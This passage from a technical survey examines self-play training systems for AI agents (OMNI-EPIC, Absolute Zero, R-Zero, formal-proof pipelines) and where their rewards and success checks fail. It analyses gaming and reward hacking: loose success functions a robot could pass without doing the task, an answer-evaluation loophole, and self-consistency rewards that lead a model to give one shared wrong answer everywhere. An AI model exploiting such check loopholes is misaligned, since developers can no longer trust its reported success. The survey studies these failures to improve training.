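In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero's tasks became deeper but narrower during training. Between the first and last blocks of training, the average number of links between steps, where one step used information from an earlier one, rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per task. Over the same period, the share of tasks that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%, even though the proposer's instructions described these as the most valuable kind. The average number of different app functions used per task also fell, from 5.9 to 5.2. Exploration narrowed even faster without the subtask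 bonus.

These runs had only four cycles of proposer and solver training, so the narrowing might have stopped later. But a proposer that explores less also has fewer outcomes to turn into tasks. In Explorer-Zero the two models start from the same weights and then train separately, so the skills the solver learns don't help the proposer reach new states. One possible remedy is to start each new proposer from the latest solver.

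## OMNI-EPIC: environments and success checks written as code

Explorer-Zero's proposer can explore only a world that somebody has already built, so an agent in a simulated house can't practise jumping over lava. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit in *OMNI-EPIC* by having language models write a new environment for every task, along with a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. Both are Python code, so in principle the system could create any world a computer can simulate. In the experiments, all the environments ran on one physics simulator, PyBullet, and the agent was a simulated R2D2 robot that could only move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or stay still.

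### From an archive to a trained robot

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of the tasks the robot has learned and those it has failed to learn. Each entry consists of an English description and the code for the environment. The researchers supplied the first three descriptions.

To propose a task, the system picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus takes these as input and describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable for the robot. It then turns the description into a program that places the objects, moves them, calculates the reward, sets the conditions for ending an attempt and checks for success. If the program crashes, the system gives the model the error message and has it try again, up to five times.

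A task filter then uses GPT-4o to compare the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decide whether it is interestingly new. If it isn't, the system discards the task.

The robot then trains on the task by reinforcement learning for two million steps, which takes about an hour. Each task gets its own network, which starts as a copy of the one that learned the most similar task. If the success function accepts the result, the task enters the archive as learned. Otherwise a language model revises the environment, perhaps by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot tries again. If the robot still can't learn the task, the task enters the archive as a failure, which helps the proposer avoid similar ones.

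The reward and the success function serve different purposes. For the task "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and a natural running motion, while the success function only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function is harder to exploit because the robot doesn't train on it. But its results still affect later training. If it wrongly marks a task as solved, the proposer may create harder tasks that require a skill the robot doesn't have, and later networks may start from a copy of the one that failed.

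### A bridge with gaps

In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. Claude 3 Opus combined the two into a new task, which counts as complete "when the robot reaches the end platform".

The code creates two platforms, each 3 metres square and half a metre thick, with their centres 25 metres apart. Between them are six segments, each 3 metres long, with gaps of 1 metre. Every segment moves up and down in a two-second cycle. At each step the reward is

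$$r = h + \frac{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}{\Delta t},$$

where $h$ is 1 if the robot is above the level of the platforms' surface and −1 if it isn't, $d$ is its horizontal distance from the centre of the end platform, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The robot therefore earns more by staying up and moving quickly towards the end.

The success function returns true when $d$ is less than 0.25 metres, which is half the platform's thickness. Half its width would be 1.5 metres. A robot standing on the platform a metre from its centre meets the task description but fails the check. Only about 2% of the platform's surface is close enough to the centre to pass. This did little harm here, because the reward draws the robot towards the centre, and the robot learned the task.

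Correcting the threshold would expose another mistake. The six segments and five gaps total 23 metres, but the space between the platforms is 22 metres, so the last segment overlaps the end platform. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, a robot still riding that segment could pass the check without standing on the platform.

### Checks that miss their descriptions

The success function runs exactly as written, but no step in the loop tests whether it matches the description. The error messages catch only programs that crash, and the filter considers only whether a task is interesting. The published code for this run contains several checks that are too easy to pass:

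| Task | What the description requires | What the code accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a zone | The cube is in the zone | The robot is in the zone, with or without the cube |
| Get onto a wall | The robot climbs on a box and jumps onto the wall | The robot touches the wall anywhere |
| Dodge balls | 60 seconds without a hit | 16 seconds without a hit |
| Start a chain reaction | The robot sets off a row of dominoes | Any one domino is falling |

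The model could measure the cube's position, because it had done so in an almost identical task earlier in the run. Even there, the description required the whole cube to be inside the zone, but the code tested only its centre, so half the cube could stick out.

In the faulty version of the cube task, the reward function contains the same mistake as the success function. It rewards the robot for approaching the zone and adds a bonus for every step spent there. The robot could learn to leave the cube behind and still pass the success check. Separate reward and success functions help only if their errors differ, which is less likely when one model writes both from the same description. Tests written by the agent being trained have a similar weakness, although here the robot doesn't decide what the code checks.

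Faldor and colleagues report only one error rate for the success function. In their study, 50 participants watched videos of the robot's attempts, read the descriptions and judged whether it had succeeded. They agreed with the function 72.7% of the time, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the run above, the function accepted 16 of the 22 tasks on which the robot trained, so a person who always answered "yes" would also have agreed with it on 72.7% of them. The study doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and some of the disagreements may have been the participants' mistakes.

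Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors than Claude 3 Opus, but Hamdi and colleagues' results with Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that the problem remains.

### Code or pictures

Faldor and colleagues also tried a model that can interpret images as a separate judge. They gave it a snapshot from each second of the attempt, the description, and the environment's code. They chose success checks written as code because the models of the time were not accurate enough in preliminary tests, though they give no figures. They expected vision models to improve, and SIMA 2 has since learned from Gemini's scores of its videos.

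Writing success checks as code limits which goals OMNI-EPIC can check. The researchers say that goals such as building a castle or arranging boxes to resemble an elephant would be difficult to check this way. The simulator records where every box is, but someone still has to define which arrangements look like an elephant. OMNI-EPIC can therefore create an environment with many boxes but be unable to check some of the most obvious goals for it.

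A vision model might also have caught some of the faulty checks. It was instructed to consider whether the environment matched the description and to fail any task that the environment made impossible. Requiring both the code and a vision model to accept an attempt would reduce false acceptances, as long as the two didn't make the same mistakes.

### How much the system invented

Faldor and colleagues ran the loop 200 times to see how varied the tasks could become. They did not train the robot but assumed that it learned every task. The tasks included football against a moving goalkeeper, sorting items from a conveyor belt and waiting at tables in a busy restaurant.

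The robot could not have done all of these tasks as described. One was to clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in the right bins, but the proposer's instructions had ruled out picking things up because the robot can't do it. The code replaces this with a different task. It treats touching an object as picking it up, and the bins are solid boxes, so an object counts as placed once it touches the right box.

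To measure diversity, the researchers used an embedding model to convert each task's description and code into a list of numbers. They reduced these lists to points on a plane, divided the plane into a grid and counted the squares with at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than a version without the archive and a version that didn't ask for interesting tasks. But each version had only three runs. If two versions were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three of the second 5% of the time. Like the counts of LMA3's goals, this measure can also count an old skill in a new setting as a new task.

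Five shorter runs included training. In one, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one. The proposer adapted to failures. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving bridge in that run, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. After it failed an obstacle course, the system generated an easier one with nine obstacles instead of ten, in which hitting an obstacle no longer ended the attempt. The robot could now succeed without avoiding the obstacles, so the revision changed the goal as well as making the task easier to learn.

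The researchers also changed parts of the proposer's input to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Past tasks chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks shown to the proposer | 7 |
| No instruction to consider what the robot can learn | 0 |

These differences are large, but each result appears to come from a single run. The last version also had instructions to create rich environments with many different objects, which may have made its tasks harder.

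The evidence that the robot built on earlier skills is stronger. Over five repetitions with 25 tasks, the median success rate was 63.2% when networks started from earlier networks and 36.8% when they started from scratch, although the confidence intervals overlap. Both groups had the same tasks and checks, so faulty checks are less likely to explain the difference.

Faldor and colleagues measured overall progress by counting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually learned, and that a language model found interesting compared with earlier ones. This count kept rising throughout the runs and was significantly higher for the full system than for the two reduced versions. But the system's own success functions determined which tasks the robot had learned, so a robot that reached the zone without its cube would have raised the count. The test of interest adds little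 because every task the robot learned passed it. This is unsurprising, since a language model had already filtered out the tasks it found uninteresting.

### Does a language model know what people find interesting?

The filter comes from an earlier method, *OMNI*, which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) designed to stop agents from spending time on learnable tasks that weren't worth learning, such as endless ways of rearranging cutlery. They argue that formulas for interestingness fail because an agent can score well on a novelty measure by producing trivial variations. A language model might do better, since it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe what interests or bores them.

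OMNI has one version for an unlimited range of tasks and another for a fixed list. The fixed-list version tracks the agent's recent success rate on each task, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a slower-moving average, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. In simplified form, the weight it gives a task is

$$w = m\,\bigl|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\bigr|,$$

where $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates, and $m$ is 1 if the language model finds the task interesting and 0.001 if it finds it boring. The agent therefore practises mostly tasks that are interesting and on which its performance is changing.

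Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent progressed equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks and made no progress on the hard ones, it would spend 14% of its practice on interesting tasks without the language model and 99% with it. In Crafter and two other environments, OMNI did better than both random choice and choice by learning progress alone.

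In Crafter, however, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were the same tasks with a number added, such as collecting several pieces of wood. A model can recognise this repetition without being able to predict which of two quite different tasks people would rather learn. OMNI-EPIC's filter has to make harder comparisons, but GPT-4o could accept a task for being any one of novel, surprising, fun to watch, challenging or useful. This low standard may be why it rejected so few tasks.

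*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* lists OMNI-EPIC among the systems that rely on this untested assumption. The study compared 175 people with five models, each of which played the same game 50 times. Players had to discover the recipes for six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After some practice, on each of 144 turns, they chose a potion, guessed its recipe and learned whether they were right. A surprise test then covered all six potions. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes, so their choices largely reflected what they wanted to learn.

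In the table, the effective number of potions is the diversity measure $D^1$ from the discussion of LMA3, calculated here from each group's average entropy. It would be 6 for a player who chose all the potions equally often.

| Player | Chose the same potion again | Effective number of potions | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
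| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. Its test score was only slightly above the 17% a player would get from knowing one potion out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list, even though it usually failed to make it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, switched potions more often than people did and learned little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, explored almost as widely as people and learned more, though its scores varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

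Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its repetition rate to 98%. Asking models to act like student participants made little difference, and the overall pattern was similar when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients. GPT-5.4, which played through a website like the one people had used, chose the same potion again 84% of the time, often after failing to make it.

These results are a warning for designers who let a model choose an agent's goals, but they don't show that OMNI-EPIC's filter is wrong. In the potion game, models had to choose what to make next, and GPT-5 may have interpreted the aim as making as many potions as possible. OMNI-EPIC explicitly prompts the model for new and interesting tasks and shows it what the robot has already tried. The potion experiment also didn't test Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o. Human choices may not be the best standard, since Gemini 2.5 Pro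 learned more recipes than people did.

A more direct test would be to show people and a language model the same archive and compare which new tasks they rate as interesting. Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch the robot, but asked them only whether it had succeeded.

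## Absolute Zero: tasks that a Python interpreter can settle

OMNI-EPIC's checks went wrong where a language model had to turn a description into code. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that translation by making a program the subject of the task. The agent writes a short Python program, and the task is to work out something about what happens when it runs. The correct answer comes from running the program, so no model has to judge the agent's answer.

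### Three questions about a program

Every task starts from a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest. Zhao and colleagues name the three types of task after forms of reasoning, and give examples of each:

- **Deduction** gives the solver the program and the input and asks for the output. One program searches a list for pairs of numbers with a given product. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the product 10, the output is the single pair (2, 5).
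- **Abduction** gives the solver the program and the output and asks for an input. One program keeps a running total of a list, looks for two totals that differ by a target number, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to make it return 1. After several failed guesses, it offered the list 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that produces the right output passes.
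- **Induction** gives the solver some inputs and outputs, along with a short message, and asks for a program. In one task, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 20 and the list 1, 2, 2, 3 gives 17. The message explains that the program sorts the list, multiplies the first number by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, then adds the results. The solver sees only half of the examples, so a program that memorises them will fail on the rest.

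In the induction example, the solver wrote a correct program but made mistakes when it worked through the examples by hand. It concluded that the listed outputs were wrong and that 17 should have been 13. If the solver had relied on that arithmetic to critique its own program, it could have rejected it, but running the program showed that it was correct.

The check may still have loopholes. In the version Zhao and colleagues published, the deduction check defines the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as Python code, so an answer that called the program on the input would seem to pass. They report no case of a solver doing this.

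### The filter and the proposer's reward

One model plays both roles. As the proposer, it sees a few of its own earlier tasks and a prompt that asks for something different. For deduction and abduction, the task filter then applies three tests:

1. The program must run on the proposed input without an error and return something.
2. It must not use certain modules, such as those for random numbers, dates and access to the operating system.
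3. It must give the same output twice.

The last test can miss some unstable programs. Python can change the order of strings in a set each time it starts, but the published test calls the program twice without restarting Python. A program whose output depends on that order could pass and later give a different answer.

The test also excludes some meaningful tasks. For example, it rejects a program that shuffles a deck of cards, because the program should give different results each time. Zhao and colleagues left out such programs to keep the test simple, but consider them a promising addition.

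To set the proposer's reward, the solver makes eight attempts at each task. If $\bar r$ is the solve rate, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Explorer-Zero's reward peaks when half the attempts succeed. This one favours harder tasks and is highest, at 0.875, when exactly one attempt in eight succeeds. But the proposer controls only the difficulty of the task, not the number of successes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is

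$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. On harder tasks, all eight attempts fail too often.

### Results on small models

Zhao and colleagues started the system with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then trained several small models on the tasks the models proposed, and tested them on programming and mathematics problems that people had written. The figures are average scores before and after training.

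| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

In 2025, the 7B coder model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on about 57,000 problems collected by people. Current models score far higher than both. The model's large improvement in mathematics from practice on programs is the more lasting result.

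Zhao and colleagues compare Absolute Zero's 15.2-point gain in mathematics with the gains of six models trained on human-selected programming problems, which averaged only 0.65 points. This comparison overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at mathematics. The two that started from the same 7B coder model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still far less than Absolute Zero gained.

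Training the proposer contributed relatively little. In a test with the general-purpose 7B model, the overall average was 46.8 when the proposer learned from its reward and 45.4 when the researchers only prompted it. Dropping two of the three task types had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.3.

### Changing the reward and the filter separately

In Absolute Zero, running the program determines both which tasks enter training and which answers are right, so the results don't show how much each use matters. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two uses separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on deduction tasks only.

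They rewarded the solver in one of two ways. The grounded reward compared its answer with the program's true output. The other was a self-consistency reward. The solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer earned

$$r_i = \frac{k_i}{16},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of attempts that gave the same answer, including itself.

The proposer earned more for tasks the solver often got wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from either the true output or the output the proposer had predicted. The filter required a program to run and give the same output twice; without it, any response in a readable format could enter training.

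The table shows accuracy on separate test questions, both for Python and for a small control language described below.

| Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
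| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own prediction | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, a solver rewarded for self-consistency, regardless of the true answer, did nearly as well on Python as one with a grounded reward. Every Python run collapsed when the filter was off. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* summarises the study as finding that collapse is the default when either the filter or the reward's grounding fails. The table doesn't support this, because training with the self-consistency reward stayed stable as long as the filter was on.

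### How agreement can replace truth

Suppose the right answer to a question is 9, but ten of a model's sixteen attempts give 7 and the other six give 9. Under the self-consistency reward, each wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16 and each right answer gets 6/16, so training makes 7 more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a similar reward based on majority voting, training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given question towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

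A model can also learn to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Asked about a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts earned the full reward because they agreed with each other.

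According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a shared answer is so easy to learn because a change to the model that moves all its answers in the same direction gains reward from every question, while a change specific to one question gains reward only from that one. This would also explain an earlier finding the paper cites, that training on 128 or fewer questions was stable but training on 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. More attempts per question may not help, since *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that using 16 or more made models collapse sooner.

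Rewarding agreement can still work, and often helps early in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority voting can replace a true check, focusing on whether the errors across a batch of questions are related. Scattered errors may largely cancel out, as with gaps in tests, but errors that all push towards answering 0 add up.

This may help explain why the filter worked. When a program has one definite output, attempts that trace it correctly will agree. When a program crashes or has no stable output, there is no right answer to agree on, and the attempts can easily agree on a stock reply instead. With the filter off, the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means its attempts almost always agreed and were almost never right.

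### A language without ambiguous outputs

The true-output reward failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on the order of items in a set, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The recorded output might be only one of several possible, so a solver could reason correctly and still receive no reward.

Pu and colleagues tested this explanation with their control language, which has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, the expression ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), SUB(y, x)) subtracts the smaller number from the larger. If x is 3 and y is 8, the output is 5. A valid expression always produces the same whole number for the same inputs.

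In this language, rewarding the true output prevented collapse even without the filter. Accuracy was 0.50 and 0.58 in the two runs, close to the original 0.53. With the self-consistency reward, it fell to 0.38 and 0.18. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter therefore holds for their Python tasks but not for this language, which already does some of the filtering. Game states, such as CookingWorld's, often have the same advantage.

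The improvements in the control language are less certain than the failures. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so chance could explain a rise from 0.53 to about 0.6 but not a fall to 0.18.

### When a grounded proposer speeds up collapse

When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it reaches complete agreement sooner, whether or not the shared answer is right.

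This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The filter admits only programs that run and give a stable output, and with the filter on, the same pair of rewards did not lead to collapse. Clean programs alone therefore can't cause the problem. The control language also gave the opposite result for final accuracy, which was 0.38 with the grounded proposer and 0.18 with the ungrounded one. The safer conclusion is that grounding the proposer's reward doesn't protect a solver whose own reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

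### Letting in some broken tasks

Pu and colleagues then loosened the Python filter gradually, using the ungrounded reward for both roles. Accuracy was 0.674 with the strict filter, 0.668 when each invalid task had a 5% chance of being admitted, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%.

Signs of trouble appeared much earlier in the training data, where the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5%. The collapse took longer to show up on a broader set of tests. At 40%, the model's average on those tests was 0.329, slightly above its initial 0.313, even though it could no longer do the task it was training on.

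The percentages describe the share of invalid tasks that the filter admits, not the share of admitted tasks that are invalid. If a fraction $v$ of proposals is invalid, the invalid share of what gets in is

$$\frac{\varepsilon v}{1-v+\varepsilon v}.$$

If half the proposals are invalid, this share is 17% at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 29% at $\varepsilon=0.4$. If 90% are invalid, the shares are 64% and 78%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a safe level of contamination for other systems, whose proposers may make invalid proposals more or less often.

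Self-play may also be less tolerant of errors than training on fixed tasks, because bad tasks can influence what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues contrast their result with *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where a check with up to 15% errors still gave most of the benefit of an error-free one. But that study added errors to a check based on the truth, whereas the solver's reward here never depended on the truth, so the difference may come from the reward as well as the proposer.

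This result doesn't show that agents should pursue only checkable goals. The filter kept out broken tasks, such as programs that crashed or had no stable output. The experiment did not include meaningful tasks that lack a definite check, such as "write a program that draws a picture a child would enjoy". An agent could get better at this, and a person could sometimes tell. Testing whether these tasks also cause collapse would require admitting them with the best available check, instead of admitting programs that don't work.

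### Running out of usable tasks

Even with the strict filter, training eventually stalled. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool. The published settings imply 128 proposals per step, so this is roughly one new task per step. When both roles had grounded rewards, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps as new tasks arrived, rose more slowly until about step 440 while the solver practised on stored tasks, and then stopped improving.

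Loosening the filter did not solve this problem. The share of usable proposals stayed flat until $\varepsilon$ exceeded 20%, and rose only in runs where training had collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that there were too few tasks of suitable difficulty for the solver. A much worse solver will find more tasks difficult, but this does not help it improve.

They also tried training with the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitting 5% of invalid tasks, to test whether the errors did harm only at the beginning. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. This is puzzling because admitting 5% from the start had reduced late accuracy only to 0.668. Random variation between runs may explain much of the drop.

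This proposer was no longer finding enough useful Python programs, though the supply of possible ones had not run out. Yu and colleagues say that proposers tend to favour neat, familiar tasks because the model is most likely to produce them. Zhao and colleagues saw a related problem when they required new programs to build on old ones. The model often wrote a program that returned the old program's result, which met the requirement without making the task harder. Proposers of formal theorems can also degenerate.

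A more capable model may take longer to reach this limit. On tasks like those in training, Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models kept improving beyond 200 steps, while the 3B model appeared to level off. Zhao and colleagues also found that the programs the 7B model proposed became more complex and varied as training went on.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play without outside information must eventually run out of things to learn. They measure how much structure a learner can extract from a stream of tasks $X$. Consider all the predictors $P$ that the learner has enough memory and computing time to use, and choose the one that minimises

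$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the predictor's description, and the second is how much the predictor still fails to predict. The learnable information is the description length of the best predictor. Trivial tasks contain little of it because a very short predictor is enough. Random noise also contains little because a longer predictor wouldn't help. The measure depends on the observer, as does Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

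A model can learn from tasks it wrote itself, even if all the information was already in its weights, because computation can turn information into a more useful form. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. A proposer can therefore write an abduction task that it couldn't solve, and running the program will still check any answer. The solver may develop a new skill by working on it, as long as the task isn't so hard that every attempt fails.

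Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend increasing the model's capacity during training and adding outside material, such as documents. Pu and colleagues also suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Adding them only at the beginning may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues started Absolute Zero with programs from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, its programming scores began higher than the ordinary version's but levelled off at about the same point, and its mathematics scores were lower.

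### Different wording, same skill

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that generated tasks must be solvable, diverse and suited to the model's current ability. Absolute Zero's filter and reward mainly address solvability and difficulty. For diversity, the system relies on showing the proposer earlier tasks and asking for a different one.

Asking for something different may change only the wording. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied this in R-Zero, which writes mathematics questions and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. One question asks how many ways there are to paint 10 houses in a row with three colours if neighbours must differ. Another describes a mayor choosing from 10 colours for 20 houses, again with no two neighbours alike. Both have the same solution. With $n$ houses and $k$ colours, the first house has $k$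 choices and each later one has $k-1$, so the answer is

$$k(k-1)^{n-1}.$$

R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording only within the same batch, so it misses questions that need the same skill in a different setting and questions that return in later rounds. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it classified as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Over five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, close to the untrained model's 42.6.

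The duplicate rates should be interpreted with some caution. GPT-4o was instructed to count questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The collection of earlier questions also grew each round, which made close matches easier to find. But this growth can't fully explain the rates, because the rate fell from 59% to 53% with Li and colleagues' own method.

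That method, R-Diverse, uses another model to turn each question into a Python program with generic variable names. The two house-painting questions should then produce similar programs. The proposer loses reward if a new question's program resembles earlier ones, and the solver also trains on some old questions to avoid forgetting them. The average mathematics score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five rounds. It was 49.9 without the penalty for similarity, and 50.5 when the penalty compared wording instead of programs.

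R-Diverse uses code to measure variety, not to check answers, and it still treats the most common answer as correct, even if the question has no answer. One question from the third round is about sequences of positive integers $a_1,\ldots,a_n$ in which $k \cdot a_k$ is a perfect square for every $k$. The task is to find the smallest $n$ for which the number of such sequences is a multiple of 100. No such $n$ exists, because there are infinitely many sequences of every length ($a_k$ can be $k$, $4k$, $9k$ and so on). The solver could still be rewarded for giving whichever number was most common.

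Even so, a method with a weaker check can do better if the check lets it train on the subject being tested. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which started all three methods from the same model, Absolute Zero scored 46.4 in mathematics, below both R-Diverse and R-Zero's peak. Its check was much stronger, but it trained on questions about programs, while the other two trained on mathematics. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject.

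Zhao and colleagues had also tried rewarding variety in Absolute Zero, partly by measuring how many edits separated a new program from earlier ones, but saw no significant improvement. Li and colleagues' results suggest this may be because programs can look quite different and still exercise the same skill.

Prism, the system in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), instead divides mathematics questions into 128 groups by meaning and gives the proposer a bonus for questions in neglected groups. Unlike Explorer-Zero, it also starts each new proposer from the latest solver. Prism scored higher than five other self-training systems on six of seven mathematics tests and beat R-Zero by about 4 points on American competition problems.

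Prism's groups come from about 12,500 human-written problems and stay fixed during training. The bonus can therefore lead the proposer back to a neglected part of known mathematics, but Prism can't detect a new area. It would assign a question from such an area to the nearest existing group, and the question would earn almost no bonus if that group was already crowded.

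## Formal proof: verified Rust programs and Lean theorems

Running a program shows what it does on one input, which was enough for Absolute Zero's deduction tasks because the answer to each is a single output. Unlike a single run, a formal proof can show that a program works on every input it might receive, as long as someone has defined "works" in mathematical terms.

### Specifications and proofs

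*Propose, Solve, Verify* trains a model to write programs in the language Rust, along with proofs that the programs are correct. A tool called Verus checks the proofs. Each task is a formal specification, which has a precondition describing the inputs the program must handle and a postcondition describing what must be true of its output. For a program that finds the largest number $m$ in a list $a_1,\ldots,a_n$, the precondition is $n>0$ and the postcondition is

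$$a_i \le m \text{ for every } i, \qquad a_i = m \text{ for some } i.$$

The program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in $m$. To prove that this works, the model also writes a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that $m$ is at least as large as every number seen so far and equal to one of them. It is true at the start, when $m$ is the first number. If the next number is larger, the program copies it into $m$, and otherwise it leaves $m$ alone, so the invariant stays true. By the end the program has seen the whole list, so the invariant has become the postcondition. Verus turns these claims into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to prove them.

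Verus is sound relative to the specification but incomplete, so it could reject a correct program if the model left out the invariant. Methods based on the advantage formula make rejected attempts less likely, so they would discourage the solver from writing some correct programs. The researchers therefore trained the solver only on programs that Verus had accepted.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately, but it can still have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean that briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in the summer of 2026.

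### Learning from verified programs

The training loop in *Propose, Solve, Verify* starts with 274 specifications translated from another verification language. A solver with 3 billion parameters makes ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checks each attempt. The researchers then retrain the solver, from its original weights, on one accepted program per specification. The proposer writes new specifications, which join the old ones for the next round.

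The proposer's weights never change, but its prompt does. Each prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, three from each level of difficulty, with labels based on the current solver's results:

| Label | Solve rate | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more | 8 to 10 |
| Medium | 20% to just under 80% | 2 to 7 |
| Hard | Above 0 but under 20% | 1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 |

The proposer is then prompted to write a new specification at one of these levels. This controls difficulty only loosely. The average solve rate was 55% for problems meant to be easy and 36% for those meant to be hard.

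A task filter removes duplicates and has Verus check each new specification with a placeholder in place of the program. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The filter saves a lot of computing time, but it doesn't change what the solver learns, because no program can pass a malformed specification.

The filter can't reliably detect logically inconsistent specifications, though the researchers say it also tests for consistency. The placeholder makes Verus accept a specification without checking a program against it. A specification that requires a number both above and below 5 would therefore pass, and the solver would waste ten attempts on it. A contradictory precondition would be worse because no input satisfies it, so every program would meet the specification and the solver could train on any of them.

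The table shows how often a single attempt passed Verus on two sets of problems that the researchers did not use for training. The sets are versions of MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises, with formal specifications. The results after training are averages over five runs.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
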